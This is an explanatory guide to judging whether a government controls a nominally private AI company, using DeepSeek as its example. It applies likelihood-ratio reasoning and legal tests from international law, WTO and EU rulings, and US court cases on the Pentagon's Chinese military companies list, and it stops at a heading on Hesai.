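# How to Judge Whether a Government Controls a Private AI Company

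## What state control means and how evidence for it is weighed

A company is nominally private if its registered owners are mostly private, whatever influence a government has over it. Many companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence are nominally private but have ties to a government, such as a state fund among the shareholders, a large public contract or a law that obliges them to cooperate. When no document records an order, outsiders have to infer from these ties whether the government directs the company's AI work.

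DeepSeek, a developer of large language models in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, shows how hard that can be. In August 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of the Chinese operating company and a national AI fund held 0.28%, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers. By November a partnership whose members include the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom had 17.3%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The US Department of Homeland Security, in an order dated July 2026 telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, called the company "privately-owned". It also pointed to the wide access that Chinese law gives intelligence services to private companies' infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders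 Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). These facts are equally consistent with an independent company under an intrusive legal system and a company that takes undisclosed orders from the state.

### Ownership, influence, control and direction

Ownership is legal title to shares, which usually brings votes and a claim on profits. A government has influence when the company takes its wishes into account but can refuse them and withstand the consequences. State control is a government's ability to decide what a company does on matters the government cares about, even against the company's wishes. State direction is the use of that ability in a particular decision or project, so a government can control a company for years without directing it.

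A government can direct a company without owning it, as the United States did with General Motors on at least one large matter. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive by threatening to withhold further bailout money. The government did not acquire its 60% stake until June, as *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) recounts. The board could have refused and gone without the money, so one could call this influence rather than control. But a right to refuse is of little use to a company that would collapse if it used it. There is no sharp line between influence and control, and the best guide to where a case falls is how much the company would lose by refusing.

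Milhaupt and Zheng's main argument is that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. The state often fails to get major decisions carried out at companies it owns, while large private companies seek its favour and carry out its policies. They say that ownership misleads when taken alone, not that it is irrelevant. Their article is older than DeepSeek and most of its rivals, so it supports general caution about relying on share registers more than it supports a verdict on any one AI developer.

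Official statements about DeepSeek are easy to misread without these distinctions. The removal order's point about Chinese law concerns capacity, since it is about what the intelligence services may do. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting outputs from American models on a vast scale to train their own. Bot Mutiny quotes the accusation as saying this was done "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker claim than direction, because a government that ordered the extraction would have known of it. Direction therefore cannot be more probable than awareness, and it may be much less probable. If, for illustration, awareness is 70% likely and a government that knew had a 30% chance of having given the order, the probability of direction is 21%.

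A government is also not a single actor. In the same month, a Chinese regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot, over data that may have reached the American company Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The Chinese state was by then also an investor in DeepSeek. An investigation is good evidence that the regulator has power over the company. But it makes it less likely that the same regulator ordered the conduct in question, though another agency might have approved it. A claim of state control is therefore clearer when it names the body that has control and the matters it controls.

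### Companies that profit from doing what the government wants

A company may do what its government wants because doing so is profitable. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang has told investors that training DeepSeek's models on more domestic chips is a major priority, and that he expects the Chinese firm Huawei to supply them. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so this could be obedience. But the headline suggests a commercial reason. American export controls cut DeepSeek off from the best foreign chips, and a company in that position would look for a domestic supplier even without government pressure.

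Milhaupt and Zheng describe how such agreement arises. Business and political elites form alliances in which a company's fortunes and the government's goals converge. Companies that show they can deliver what the party-state wants receive subsidies and market access, while those that keep their distance risk falling behind. Under those conditions, nearly every successful company will look compliant, so compliance is poor evidence that anyone gave it an order.

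Control means that the government can prevail against the company's wishes, so conduct that the company wanted anyway is not evidence of it. The informative cases are those in which the two wanted different things and the company gave way to its own detriment. Looking only at these cases can miss control, however, because managers who expect to lose a dispute may never start one. A long record without open conflict is therefore compatible with either independence or very thorough control.

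### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how much a signal should change an observer's mind. It is how much more often the signal appears in state-controlled companies than in others:

likelihood ratio = (share of controlled companies with the signal) ÷ (share of other companies with the signal)

To use the ratio, one converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies them by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

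In an example with illustrative figures, a large company has a 20% chance of being state-controlled before anyone looks at the evidence, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If 95% of controlled companies and 90% of other large companies have a Communist Party organisation (a party cell, branch or committee inside the firm), finding one multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 0.264 and the probability to about 21%. The observer learns almost nothing from finding a party organisation, even though almost every controlled company has one.

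Now suppose instead that the company abandoned a profitable plan on government orders. Say that observers see a costly reversal of this kind in 40% of controlled companies and in 4% of the rest, since an independent company will also obey some orders, such as a lawful product recall. The ratio is 10, the odds go from 0.25 to 2.5, and the 20% becomes about 71%. Counting companies gives the same answers:

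| Signal | Among 200 controlled companies | Among 800 others | Controlled share of those with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | 190 | 720 | 190 of 910, or 21% |
| Costly reversal on government orders | 80 | 32 | 80 of 112, or 71% |

Among controlled companies, a reversal is less common than the other signal, and 60% of them never show one. It is still the better evidence of control because it is much rarer among companies the state does not control.

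The right comparison is with companies that resemble the one being judged in everything except state control. If the observer instead compares it with private firms of every size, and only 30% of those have a party organisation, the ratio rises to about 3.2 and the probability to 44%, but most of that increase reflects the company's size.

The starting probability also matters. With a likelihood ratio of 10, an analyst who starts at 5% ends at about 34%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 91%. Two analysts can agree on how strongly a reversal suggests state control and still disagree about whether the state controls the company. Nobody has measured these frequencies well for real AI developers, so the arithmetic mainly helps show which assumption the conclusion depends on.

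### Common causes and missing evidence

An observer may multiply the ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent of one another both among controlled companies and among uncontrolled ones. Often they are not. Suppose a city government picks a company as its local champion, and then a municipal fund buys a stake, the mayor visits and the company receives a subsidy. If each of these three signals had a ratio of 3 and all were independent, their combined ratio would be 27, which would raise a 20% chance of control to 87%. But if all three follow from the city's choice, and anyone who knew of the first could have predicted the rest, their combined ratio is only 3, which raises the chance to 43%. Real cases mostly fall between the two. Commercial success can also produce several signals at once, since according to Milhaupt and Zheng, large Chinese companies of every ownership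 type tend to have subsidies and close ties to officials.

Similarly, several reports can come from one source. The details of DeepSeek's autumn fundraising appeared in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. A Chinese account, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), repeated its figure that state investors had supplied about 27% of the money, so the two articles count as one source for that figure. Yicai Global worked from company registration records, so its list of investors is a separate check on who took part, though the records do not disclose the size of the round. Government documents can overlap too. The footnotes of the Homeland Security order cite a congressional committee's report on DeepSeek, so treating the order and the report as two separate findings counts part of the evidence twice.

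The same arithmetic applies to missing evidence. Suppose that in an open system 60% of written orders to controlled companies come to light, and that none ever surface at independent companies. A search that finds nothing then has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers a 20% chance of control to about 9%. Where the law forbids disclosure and punishes leaks, perhaps 2% of such orders surface, so the same result has a ratio of 0.98 and leaves the probability just under 20%. Finding no orders there is weak evidence of independence. It is not evidence of control, because a search at an independent company would also find nothing. An analyst who treats the lack of documents as proof of a well-kept secret makes the theory of state control impossible to refute.

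### Standards of proof

The law sets several thresholds for how probable control must be before anyone acts on it. The lowest is suspicion, which may rest on very little. Internet users have speculated that DeepSeek has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences because its Beijing office is on the same street as one of the academy's institutes. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* reports the rumour and adds that no available evidence confirms it. Later events sometimes test such speculation. Before DeepSeek's first outside fundraising closed in June 2026, there was talk that China's main state chip fund would lead it. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the largest backer was Liang himself, with about 20 billion yuan.

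Substantial evidence is the next standard above suspicion. US courts use it to review the findings of government agencies, and it is a low standard, requiring only enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion. It doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A judge who applies it asks whether the agency's finding is defensible, not whether it is true, so opposite findings could both pass on a mixed record. "More likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases, means a probability above 50%. "Clear and convincing" evidence must make the conclusion highly probable, and courts generally put no figure on it. In the worked example, the evidence of the party organisation leaves the probability of state control well below the civil standard. The costly reversal raises it to 71%, which meets that standard, but many judges would hesitate to call the case clear and convincing.

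American intelligence analysts use a different scheme. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, issued as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, ties words to ranges of probability. Analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | Likelihood terms | Alternative terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
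| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, the company with the party organisation is "unlikely" to be controlled and the one with the costly reversal is "likely" to be. If the three agencies used "likely" in this sense in their September advisory, they put the probability of Chinese government awareness between 55% and 80%.

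ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that estimate, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst may judge control likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one anonymous source or on guessed frequencies like those above. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive gives percentages for likelihood but doesn't define the confidence levels. As a result, according to NIU, the US intelligence agencies' own university, analysts and agencies have used the term "confidence" inconsistently.

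ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their judgment. For a nominally private AI company, the first alternative to assess is usually that it is acting for profit. A useful indicator would be what the company does when the most profitable choice differs from what the government wants.

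How much proof is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let A be the harm from acting against a company that is in fact independent, and B the harm from failing to act against one that the state controls. If p is the probability of control, acting is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, that is, when p is greater than A ÷ (A + B). For example, an office that removes an independent company's app from its computers loses some convenience. If keeping an app that a state uses to spy would do nine times as much harm, the office should remove the app when the probability of control is above 10%. If the measure would ruin the company, and wrongly ruining it is three times as bad as failing to act against a state-controlled one, the threshold is 75%.

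The kind of proof a government needs, as well as the amount, depends on what it wants to do. To keep sensitive data away from a company, it may need to show only capacity, meaning that a foreign state could reach the data. To hold that state responsible for something the company did, it will normally need evidence of exercise, meaning that the state directed the act.

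## Legal tests that courts and trade bodies use

A government must meet one legal test to accuse a foreign state over a company's conduct and a different one to put a duty on the company's exports. The five most important tests were not written for AI developers, and some apply to a founder-owned company only by analogy. They still show which evidence of state control judges have accepted and which they have rejected.

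### When a state answers for a company's acts

Attribution is the legal step of treating a company's act as the act of a state. The main rules are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as binding custom. The starting point is that a state does not answer for what private people and companies do. Four articles mark out what it does answer for:

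- Under Article 4, a state answers for its own organs, such as ministries, courts and the army.
- Under Article 5, it answers for a body that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while the body is using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as acts of the state and its ticket sales do not.
- Under Article 8, it answers for people or companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
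- Under Article 11, it answers for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the US embassy and decided to prolong it. Merely expressing approval is normally not enough.

Article 8 is the relevant rule for a company that has no official status but may be taking government orders, and courts have disagreed about how much control it requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on Nicaragua's case over the contras, rebels whom the United States financed and supplied. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the rebels' abuses. General control over a force that depended heavily on American aid was not enough, and Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses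 took place.

In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser standard, "overall control", in its judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it pays and equips the group and also takes part in planning and supervising its military operations. The standard does not require proof that the state ordered each crime.

The International Court of Justice (2007) had to choose between the two standards when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. The court accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important military activities without Belgrade's support. It still refused to treat them as a de facto organ of the Serbian state. That would have required "complete dependence", and their disputes with Belgrade over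 strategy showed that they had some real independence. The court also rejected overall control as a basis for state responsibility, because it stretched the necessary connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility almost to breaking point. Bosnia therefore had to prove that Belgrade had given instructions for the Srebrenica operation or had effectively controlled it, and Bosnia failed to prove either.

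Bosnia, as the accuser, had the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and it applied this standard to attribution as well as to the killings. A less serious charge, such as one over a company's theft of data, might face a lower standard.

Serbia had also withheld parts of its Supreme Defence Council's papers, and the Court declined to make it produce unedited copies. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) argued that the Court should have demanded them and, if Serbia refused, should have drawn inferences more freely. The objection has some force, because a careful state will rarely lose if its accuser must prove a specific order and the state holds the only copies. But governments keep defence papers secret for many reasons, so a refusal to hand them over should count as only weak evidence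 against them.

Al-Khasawneh also preferred overall control for cases in which the state and the group share a criminal aim. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited* (Cassese 2007) favours it too, at least for organised armed groups. Cassese, who had been a judge in the Tadić appeal, thought the Court had not addressed the case law supporting overall control. Even if they are right, it is unclear how a test about planning military operations would apply to a software company.

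International law treats a company as separate from the state even when the state owns it. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which settled claims arising from Iran's revolution, did not hold Iran responsible when a state-owned oil company took over property, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases the tribunal found that the state had used its control of a company to bring about a particular result, and attributed that result to the state.

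Serbia did lose on a separate ground. Parties to the Genocide Convention must do what they can to prevent genocide, and how much they must do depends partly on their capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government, it must have known of a serious risk, and it did nothing. Bosnia did not have to show that an attempt to prevent the genocide would have succeeded. According to the American general Wesley Clark, Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, said that he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander against the killings and the commander had not listened. Milošević denied saying it. If he did say it, the remark is evidence that Serbia knew of the risk and had influence over the Bosnian Serbs, but did not control them.

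A state could therefore breach its duty to prevent genocide even if its influence was too weak for the genocide to be attributed to it. The Court confined this reasoning to the Genocide Convention and did not decide whether states have a more general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. The judgment does not settle whether governments must restrain AI companies, although some arms treaties do give states duties regarding private firms.

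### Public bodies at the World Trade Organization

Under the WTO's agreement on subsidies, an importing country may put an extra duty on goods that a foreign government has subsidised. A government can subsidise exporters indirectly, for instance by having a steelmaker sell them cheap steel, so the agreement also covers subsidies from "any public body". It covers private bodies too, if a government has entrusted or directed them to provide the subsidy.

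In WTO dispute DS379, China challenged American duties on steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The US Commerce Department had classed Chinese suppliers of steel, rubber and petrochemicals as public bodies because the state owned most of their shares. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2011) rejected the classification of these suppliers, holding that a public body must hold or exercise governmental authority. A majority stake does not prove that the government meaningfully controls a company, much less that it has given the company governmental authority.

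An express grant of authority in a statute is the clearest evidence. Without one, an investigator can rely on a company's sustained practice of performing governmental functions. Many formal signs of control may also support the inference, if there is evidence that the government has meaningfully used that control.

The WTO Appellate Body presumed neither that a company is a public body nor that it is private. The investigating authority carries the burden of proof and must seek evidence. The US Commerce Department had at times used its own five-factor test, which covered ownership, government presence on the board, control over the company's activities, pursuit of government policies and creation by statute. In these investigations, it had asked the companies only about ownership.

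The result was the opposite for state-owned banks, because Commerce had evidence beyond shareholdings. Chinese law required banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy, the government appointed the chief executives of the big state banks, and the Bank of China had told investors that lenders must take government policy into account. The Appellate Body found that this evidence supported Commerce's conclusion, but did not say that it would have reached the same conclusion itself.

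Some of this evidence is better than the rest at telling controlled banks from independent ones. The banking law applied to commercial banks in general, so its likelihood ratio is near 1, although it helps to show that lending served a governmental purpose. The power to appoint chief executives is more informative, because governments do not normally have that power over independent banks.

The United States had objected that a government could present itself as a mere shareholder while secretly giving orders. The Appellate Body answered that one cannot interpret a treaty on the assumption that a party will try to evade it, and that the rule on private bodies entrusted or directed by a government already deals with evasion. That may be the right way to read a treaty, but an investigator who suspects a secret order still has to find evidence of it.

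China later argued that an authority must also tie the particular transaction to a governmental function. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2019, holding that whether an entity is a public body depends on its core characteristics and its relationship with government, in a passage reproduced by Third World Network, an advocacy group. Once an authority has shown that a company is a public body, all of the company's acts count as the state's, whatever their character, according to a summary by Japan's trade ministry, METI. This goes further than Article 5 on state responsibility, which the 2011 ruling had cited to support its own reading. The 2019 ruling would attribute to the state even the railway's ticket sales, which Article 5 treats as private.

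### Inferring involvement in one decision

The European Union restricts the aid its member states may give to companies. In 1999 the European Commission, which enforces the rules, found that France had unlawfully aided Stardust Marine, a yacht business. Subsidiaries of Crédit Lyonnais, a state-controlled bank, had provided the business with loans, guarantees and new capital. France challenged the decision, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in 2002.

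The judges agreed that the money was state money because the state could direct its use. But a state that can control a company does not necessarily do so in every case, and the company may have acted on its own. The Commission therefore had to show that public authorities were involved in some way in the decisions to support Stardust, but it had shown only that the state controlled the companies that made those decisions.

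The Court recognised that outsiders will struggle to prove an instruction when the state and the company are close. It did not require proof that officials had specifically told the company to give the aid. The Commission may infer their involvement from a set of indicators:

- whether the company is part of the structure of public administration
- whether it competes with private firms on normal market terms
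- whether public law or ordinary company law governs it
- how closely the authorities supervise its management
- anything else that makes it unlikely that they stayed out of the decision, including the size, content and terms of the measure

*Stardust Marine* is probably the best model for judging a company when no document records an order, because it focuses on the particular decision and still allows circumstantial proof. The size of a measure, for example, is evidence because ministers are more likely to have known about a loan of a billion euros than about one of fifty thousand. But most of the other indicators describe how close the company is to the state in general, and an authority that relies on them too heavily will presume involvement from control, which is the mistake the Court corrected.

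The ruling covers companies over which the state has a dominant influence, so it would seldom apply directly to an AI developer controlled by its founder. It applies more naturally when a state-owned bank or telecoms company supports such a developer and the question is whether the government was behind the support.

### Presumptions of state control

An importing country may impose antidumping duties on goods exported at unfairly low prices. The US Commerce Department classifies China as a non-market economy and presumes that the Chinese state controls every exporter there. An exporter that does not rebut the presumption pays the country-wide duty rate, which is often far higher than the rate for firms that do. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the practice in *Sigma* (1997), partly because exporters have the best access to information on their own relations with the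 state.

To obtain a separate rate, an exporter must show that it is independent in law and in fact. On the law, Commerce looks for the absence of restrictions in the firm's business and export licences, and for legislation or other formal measures that decentralise control of companies. On the facts, it examines whether the firm

- sets its own export prices
- negotiates and signs its own contracts
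- chooses its managers without government interference
- keeps its export earnings and decides for itself what to do with profits and losses

In the case of Advanced Technology & Materials, a Chinese maker of diamond sawblades, much depended on who chose the managers. The company's controlling shareholder was a research institute wholly owned by the Chinese state. Commerce at first gave the company a separate rate, but the US Court of International Trade sent the decision back because of the state owner's influence over the board and, through it, over management. Commerce then withdrew the separate rate, and the Federal Circuit affirmed the result in 2014. In later cases Commerce has treated majority state ownership as enough by itself to deny a separate rate, because it gives the government at least the potential to control the company. Majority state ownership can therefore decide an American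 dumping case, although it is not enough by itself in a WTO subsidy case.

The EU had a similar presumption, which China challenged in *EC–Fasteners*, a dispute over screws and bolts. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that the antidumping agreement does not permit such a presumption. Exporters are normally entitled to individual duties. An authority may treat several exporters and the state as a single supplier if the evidence supports it, for example because they share shareholders and managers or because the state controls or materially influences prices and output. But the authority must establish this rather than leave each company to disprove it. A WTO panel reached the same conclusion about the American presumption in 2016. WTO rulings do not change American law by themselves, and Commerce has kept its approach.

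Putting the burden of proof on the party that has the documents has some merit, but a company may then have to prove a negative, such as that no official ever telephoned with instructions. It also makes the result hard to use elsewhere, because an exporter that never answers Commerce's questions pays the same country-wide rate as exporters that the state does control. Paying that rate is therefore weak evidence of state control and even weaker evidence of state direction.

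### Companies as their state's alter ego

A creditor with an unpaid claim against a foreign state may try to collect from a company that the state owns. American courts presume that the company is separate from the state. The Supreme Court set out two ways to overcome that presumption in its 1983 ruling on a suit by the Cuban state bank Bancec against the bank now called Citibank. The creditor must show either that the state controls the company so extensively that the company is its agent, or that treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice.

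Citibank succeeded because treating Bancec as separate from the Cuban government would have been unjust. Bancec was suing Citibank over a letter of credit, while Cuba had seized Citibank's branches. Bancec had since ceased to exist, so the Cuban government would have benefited if Bancec's claim had succeeded, without having to answer for the seizure.

*Crystallex* (2019) turned on extensive control. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had won an arbitration award of about $1.2 billion after Venezuela took away its rights to a gold deposit. It sought to collect from the national oil company, PDVSA, by seizing shares in the American parent company of the refiner Citgo. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit weighed five factors:

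1. how much economic control the government has over the company
2. whether the company's profits go to the government
3. how far officials manage the company or take part in its daily affairs
4. whether the government is the real beneficiary of the company's conduct
5. whether keeping the two separate would let the state enjoy the benefits of American courts while avoiding its obligations

Venezuela's president appointed PDVSA's directors, and the government made the company sell oil to favoured buyers at a discount. The court allowed Crystallex to proceed against the shares. Crystallex did not have to connect PDVSA to the loss of the gold deposit, because control over the company as a whole is enough under this branch of the test.

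But the control must go well beyond what an ordinary majority shareholder has. Evidence like Crystallex's would be unusual for a nominally private AI company, whose founder and other private investors would normally be entitled to most of the profits.

### One AI company under all five tests

Suppose the founder of an AI company owns 60% of it, while city funds own 30% and have the right to approve its chief executive. A statute empowers the company to certify other developers' models before release. The company also exports servers and gives local manufacturers cheap computing time, and it has extracted outputs from a foreign developer's models without permission. Nobody has found a government order for any of this.

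Under the law of state responsibility, the extraction is not the state's act, because the accuser has no evidence that the state gave instructions for the operation or had effective control over it, and the company was not using its certification power during the extraction.

In a subsidy case against the manufacturers' exports, an investigator could find that the company is a public body, because the same certification power is governmental authority granted by statute. The company's discounted computing time would then count as the state's conduct, even though it has nothing to do with certification. An investigator who borrowed the *Stardust Marine* approach would look at the discount itself. If the company lost money on the discount and gave it only to manufacturers in industries on the city's list of favoured industries, the city was probably involved.

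The company would probably also be denied a separate American antidumping rate for its servers, because it cannot choose its chief executive freely. But a creditor of the state probably could not seize the company's assets, because the founder is entitled to most of the profits and officials do not run its daily affairs.

If a ministry's written instruction to extract the outputs then came to light, it would reverse the result on attribution under the law of state responsibility, but probably not the results of the other tests. The extraction would count as the state's act, but the state would be responsible for it only if it also broke one of the state's international obligations. It is unclear whether extracting a model's outputs does.

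Effective control and *Stardust Marine* both require state involvement in the specific act. The other standards accept general control or authority, although they differ over how much an investigator or creditor must show. (The Pentagon's 1260H list rests on a separate statute with its own definitions.)

| Test | Who carries the burden | Is majority state ownership enough? | What the evidence must concern | Case and result |
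|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility: effective control | Accusing state | No | The specific operation | Bosnia v. Serbia: killings not attributed to Serbia |
| Overall control | Prosecution, in Tadić | No | The armed group in general | Tadić: Belgrade had overall control |
| WTO public body | Investigating authority | No | The company's authority and ties to government in general | DS379: finding rejected for suppliers, upheld for banks |
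| *Stardust Marine* | European Commission | No | The specific decision, which indicators may prove | Aid decision annulled |
| US separate rate | Exporter, which must disprove control | Yes, in recent practice | General control, including potential control | Advanced Technology & Materials: separate rate denied |
| Bancec and Crystallex | Creditor | No | Extensive general control, or else fraud or injustice | PDVSA treated as Venezuela's alter ego |

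## US court rulings on alleged Chinese state ties

Each year the Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The June 2026 list names 188 (Werner, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *WuXi AppTec Added to DOW's 1260H List*). Several listed companies have sued. In a lawsuit, the Pentagon must disclose part of its evidence, and a judge rules on each item. Much of that evidence, such as a small state shareholding or an official research title, is the kind outsiders find when they look into an AI developer. However, the law behind the list does not require a company to be under state control to belong on it.

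### What Section 1260H asks

Congress first told the Pentagon to name "Communist Chinese military companies" in 1998 and has widened the definition several times since. Chief Judge James Boasberg recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The current law is Section 1260H of a defence act passed in 2021. As first enacted, it covered companies that the Chinese military or a related body owned or controlled, and companies that acted as its agents. It also covered any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. A company can count as a contributor if, among other things, it

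- knowingly receives state assistance through science and technology programmes that the military-industrial planning apparatus started
- has an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)
- has premises in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone
- advertises on military procurement platforms

An independent company could do any of these.

In December 2024 Congress broadened the law again. A company now qualifies if it is "affiliated with" any of a longer list of state bodies, and affiliation means only a "close formal or informal association". That list includes MIIT and SASAC, the agency that manages the central government's shareholdings. Congress also added official titles such as "Single Champion" and "Little Giant" to the forms of assistance that can make a company a contributor. The sensor maker Hesai said in a court filing that thousands of firms are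 Little Giants, including sellers of clothing and watches. The Pentagon must now publish a reason for each listing, though some of the reasons in the June 2026 list are a single sentence.

The penalties for being on the list have also grown. The Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 the ban will extend to what it buys through contractors, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

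Judges check whether substantial evidence supports the listings, and they are especially deferential on national security. But under the Chenery principle, named after a 1940s Supreme Court case, they may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made it. An agency can therefore win with weak evidence, or lose despite good evidence because it explained its decision badly.

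### Xiaomi

The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi under the 1998 law in January 2021. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, the supporting memo cited the chief executive's award from MIIT for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" and the company's plans to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the makers of a chili sauce and an infant formula.

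Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing that March in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*. He read the old law as requiring effective control, which the award did not show. He also did not accept that working on technology with both civilian and military uses was enough. The second point matters more for AI developers, because they all invest in AI whether or not a state controls them. The investment is therefore not evidence for or against state control (it has a likelihood ratio of 1).

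### DJI

DJI, a privately owned company in Shenzhen, is the world's largest maker of drones. The Pentagon has listed it as a Chinese military company since October 2022. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected most of the evidence for the listing.

The Pentagon claimed that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned DJI because three investment companies under SASAC had put money into it. By the time of the lawsuit, the Pentagon could identify only one of them, China Chengtong, as a current shareholder. Its sources were press articles and a commercial database, and none gave the size of the stake. Friedman accepted that Chengtong had some stake but held that "owned" in this statute requires some degree of control, and the Pentagon had no evidence that Chengtong took part in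 DJI's operational decisions.

The Pentagon's finding that Chengtong held shares in DJI was lawful, but it could easily be false. DJI had told the Pentagon in two letters that Chengtong was no longer an investor, and a DJI executive later swore that Chengtong had left by June 2023. The judge could not consider the sworn statement because it was not in the Pentagon's file, and he allowed the Pentagon to trust the database over the unsworn letters.

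The evidence of affiliation with MIIT was even weaker. A DJI safety manager, who was also a professor, had led part of a ministry research project that he left in 2022. Friedman thought this showed little about the manager's current ties to the ministry and even less about DJI's. He gave more weight to DJI's role as a main drafter of a national safety standard for civilian drones, but considered one past collaboration too little to amount to a close relationship. Large manufacturers in many countries help write technical standards, so this role would be weak evidence of state control in any case.

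The Pentagon also tried to place DJI in a military-civil fusion zone in the city of Xi'an. It confused two different zones and implied that one of them contained DJI's headquarters, which is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. Its only remaining evidence was DJI's 2019 announcement that it planned to build a research centre in Xi'an, and nothing showed that the company had done so. Friedman rejected this ground too. DJI had admitted in its complaint that it rented an office in the relevant zone, but the judge could not use that admission because the Pentagon had failed to put it in its file.

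The surviving ground was that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center in December 2020. The commission also has a role in planning for military mobilisation. Friedman upheld the listing because one qualifying form of assistance is enough to make a company a "military-civil fusion contributor", and because he also found that drones have substantial military uses.

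McNabb (2025) reports in *DJI Responds to U.S. Court Ruling, Reaffirms No Military Ties* that DJI nevertheless said the ruling affirmed its position that the Chinese government does not control it. DJI's claim overstates the result, because the judge found that the Pentagon had not proved ownership but did not find that DJI is independent.

DJI appealed, and the appeals court in Washington decided the case on 14 August 2026. Garcia (2026) wrote the opinion for the three judges in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. DJI argued that its recognition as a technology centre only made it eligible for benefits and that the Pentagon had not shown it received any. The Pentagon relied on a news article about DJI's recognition as one of 1,636 such centres. According to the article, a centre "enjoys many policy benefits", including cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million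 yuan and tax breaks on imported equipment.

The court allowed the Pentagon to infer that DJI was receiving these benefits because the article described them as things a centre has, a company would normally take a tax break if it could, and DJI had a long record of applying for other subsidies. It gave no weight to a statement by DJI's lawyers that the company had never received anything through the programme.

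The inference is sensible, but it concerns money, not control. DJI says units of Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia have the same title. If so, the title mainly identifies companies with large research departments. An AI developer with a comparable title would look only slightly more likely to be state-controlled than a similar company without one.

The appeals court reversed Friedman on whether DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out everything except the heading in the section of its report on this question. Friedman had relied on the arguments of the government's lawyers and on facts from other parts of the report, such as soldiers in Russia and Ukraine fitting DJI drones with explosives. Garcia held that this broke the Chenery principle, because nobody outside the government could tell whether the Pentagon had relied on those facts. The court sent the question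 back to Friedman, who may now read the classified version. It did not find the evidence of contribution inadequate.

The Pentagon listed DJI again in June 2026. Its new reasons included a Single Champion title and an affiliation with the People's Armed Police. The appeals court said it was unclear whether the new reasons had factual support.

### Hesai

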